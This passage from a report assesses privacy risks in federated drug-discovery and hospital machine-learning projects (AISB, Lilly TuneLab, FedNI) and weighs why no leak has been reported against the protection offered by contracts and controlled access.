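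Results published with Apheris' *OpenFold Expands AI for Biological Modeling Mission with Two New Members* (2025) cover a model trained on 20,167 private structures and tested on 1,056 others. The share of small molecules that the model placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. This gain looks much larger than MELLODDY's, although the measures are not comparable. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* adds that the shared model beat every model refined on one partner's data alone.

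The most detailed account of the training is Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. The system ran on NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source framework for federated learning. Each company trained in its own cloud environment, which allowed only outgoing connections, and sent a model update of roughly 2 gigabytes after every ten training steps. Each step combined eight batches, so each update covered 80 batches. If each of a company's 16 processors handled one structure per batch, an update would reflect 1,280 structures, about a third of an average company's collection. Over almost a month of training, each structure would have contributed many times.

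These figures suggest that reconstructing a single structure from an update would be hard. The graph experiments are weak evidence either way, because OpenFold3 is a very different kind of network from a GCN or GAT, and a protein complex has thousands of atoms, while a drug molecule has perhaps 30. A leak would be more serious than in MELLODDY, though, because each record contains both a compound and the protein it binds to, so a single record could disclose both a drug candidate and its target.

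Apheris describes the merging of updates as privacy-preserving but mentions neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy. It also does not say who hosts the central server, so it is unclear whether the host could inspect one company's update. NVIDIA FLARE supports such protections, but a federation has to switch them on.

Apheris also states that attack-based tests confirm that the trained models do not leak sensitive information, but it does not describe the attacks, the error rates or the data. These details would be useful because the participating companies own the finished weights and can query the model as often as they like. A company could, for instance, use the model to fit a compound it suspects was in the training data into a protein, and check whether the result is suspiciously exact.

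A second project, AISB Bind, is under way in late 2026. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson plan to train a model that predicts how tightly small molecules bind to proteins. They will use screening results as well as structures, so some of the data will be the same kind as MELLODDY's, and its membership tests would be a sensible starting point for assessing privacy risks. Secure aggregation would also hide less with four members than it did with MELLODDY's ten.

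### Biotech companies in Lilly TuneLab

Lilly TuneLab connects one large company with many small ones. Eli Lilly launched it in September 2025 to give selected biotech companies access to models trained on its own research data, which it says cost more than a billion dollars to produce. DCAT's *Lilly Launches AI Drug-Discovery Platform for Biotech Partners* reports that the data cover hundreds of thousands of molecules and that partners contribute training data in return. They contribute through federated learning, running the models on their own infrastructure and sending back only model updates (Buntz, 2025, *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*).

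Rhino Federated Computing, not Lilly, operates TuneLab's federated system, including its server. The system also uses NVIDIA FLARE. Tamarind Bio says that, in the second version of TuneLab, it runs the models' predictions in a separate private space for each member, while Rhino continues to operate the training. Because a third party runs the server, Lilly need not receive a biotech's update directly, but the biotech has to trust Rhino.

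Lilly is exposed mainly through the finished model, since any biotech that uses it could test whether a compound was in Lilly's training data. The main risk for a biotech is its update, which may average over very little data. A firm with 200 compounds can hide each one among at most 199 others, and all 200 may belong to the same programme. If only a few firms take part in a round, even the sum of their updates could reveal a good deal about the smallest firm.

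Rhino Federated Computing lists privacy-enhancing technologies and confidential computing (processing inside sealed hardware) among its platform's features, but the list doesn't show which of them TuneLab uses. If TuneLab's models take molecular graphs as input, GRAIN's results would be relevant to a biotech that trained on very small batches. If they take fingerprints, MELLODDY's results would be the better guide.

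| | MELLODDY | AISB, first project | Lilly TuneLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the central server | Owkin | Apheris supplies the software; host not named | Rhino Federated Computing |
| What the members send | Gradients of the shared trunk, for every batch | Model updates of about 2 gigabytes, every ten steps | Model updates |
| Documented protections | Secure aggregation with a hidden total, private heads, outside security audit, membership tests | Training in each company's environment, outgoing connections only, access policies, contracts | Training on each partner's infrastructure, server run by a third party |
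| Stated without details | The findings of the security audit | Privacy-preserving aggregation, attack tests on the model | Privacy technologies listed for Rhino's platform in general |

Another group, FAITE, focuses on biological drugs such as antibodies. It is running a pilot with five drug companies, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*.

### Hospital graphs in simulations and in practice

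Research on federated patient networks began with public data. In FedNI, an early example published in 2022, Peng, Wang and colleagues built networks from two public collections of brain scans, with each node representing a person and each edge joining similar people. They then divided the networks among simulated hospitals. This cut the edges between hospitals, and many patients lost some of their neighbours.

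FedNI tries to solve this by generating the missing neighbours. Each simulated hospital hides some of its patients and trains a model to predict their features and links from the rest. The hospitals train this generator together, use it to add artificial patients at the boundaries of their graphs, and then train a shared GCN. The shared GCN predicted disease more accurately than models trained separately or with ordinary federated learning.

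The method does not send individual patients' data between hospitals, which is an advantage over schemes that exchange vectors for linked patients. But it creates a new risk because the hospitals share a model designed to generate realistic patients. If the model overfits, an artificial neighbour could closely resemble a real patient at another hospital. A simulation on public scans can measure the gain in accuracy, but it involves no confidential data and no partner institutions that might distrust each other.

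Few medical studies of federated learning of any kind have been applied in real life. *Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 612 articles and classed only 5.2% of them, about 32, as real-life applications. Most of the rest were proofs of concept. Medical images were the most common type of data.

Real deployments can be large. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites to train a model that outlines brain tumours. The Cancer AI Alliance, a group of leading US cancer centres, trains models on patient data that stay behind each centre's firewall. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases*, the centres exchange only model weights and decide for themselves which data to use. The alliance's platform supports differential privacy and encryption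 for projects that need more protection, which suggests that the other projects run without them.

There seems to be no well-known case of hospitals training a GNN on a patient network that spans them. The legal and technical hurdles are higher than for scans, because the hospitals would have to keep exchanging information about linked patients. Attacks that infer links between patients are therefore more relevant to systems hospitals may build later than to current ones. Brain connection maps are closer to practical use, because each map is a complete record that a federation can handle much like a scan.

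### Why no reported leak is weak evidence

No leak of training data through a working federation's updates or finished model has become widely known. Hospitals have stopped projects because such a leak was possible, as in the Swedish heart failure study, but they acted on a regulator's assessment rather than an incident.

An honest-but-curious attacker would be very hard to notice. Without secure aggregation, the server's operator receives every update and can copy them, then run gradient inversion months later on another computer. A partner can test the finished model on its own machines. Neither has to send an unusual message or break into anything, so the victim's security logs would look normal.

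The consequences would also be hard to trace. Suppose a company learns through a membership test that a rival is working on a certain family of compounds, and starts its own programme a year later. The rival might eventually see a similar compound in a patent application, but it would have no particular reason to suspect the federation, because drug companies often arrive at similar compounds independently by reading the same papers and pursuing the same targets.

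Reporting rules do not fill this gap. Under the GDPR, a hospital generally has to notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, so it won't report a breach it doesn't detect. A drug company that loses a trade secret usually has no comparable duty and may prefer to keep the loss quiet.

The number of federations is small too. If each of ten federations had a 20% chance of leaking something valuable, and victims discovered and publicised one leak in 20, each federation would have a 1% chance of a public incident. There would then be about a 90% chance that none of the ten had one. These rates are invented, but they show that leaks could be frequent even with no public incidents. Federations would provide better evidence by regularly attacking their own updates and models and publishing the results. MELLODDY did part of this by publishing its risk analysis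 and the accuracy of its membership attack, but not the findings of its security audit.

### The case for contracts and controlled access

People who run federations can fairly reply that a real attacker faces risks that an attacker in a paper does not. A drug company caught attacking its partners could be sued, lose its place in the federation and find nobody willing to work with it again. It would also have to involve skilled employees, any of whom might report it. Few research directors would take that risk for a 3% chance of identifying one compound.

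Contracts also close a gap in trade secret law. The EU's trade secrets directive generally allows people to study and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to. A partner that holds the finished model might therefore argue that the directive allows it to run a membership test, unless its contract forbids attempts to extract training data. The AISB network's contracts separate what each company brings from what the companies create together. MELLODDY's risk analysis relies on legal rules to address the one attack that secure aggregation could not stop.

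These measures work best against partners with a reputation to protect. They do less against an outsider who breaks into a partner's systems, or an employee who takes the model to a new job. They also deter less when an attack leaves no trace, because the attacker is unlikely to be caught.

Controlled access can raise the chance of catching misuse. If partners can use the finished model only through a service that records every query, someone who submits 125,000 variants of a rival's patented core structure will leave an obvious pattern in the logs. However, the service's operator can then see which molecules the partners are asking about, and those are trade secrets too. Running the service separately inside each company would protect the queries better, but then the logs would deter misuse only if the company let an outsider check them.
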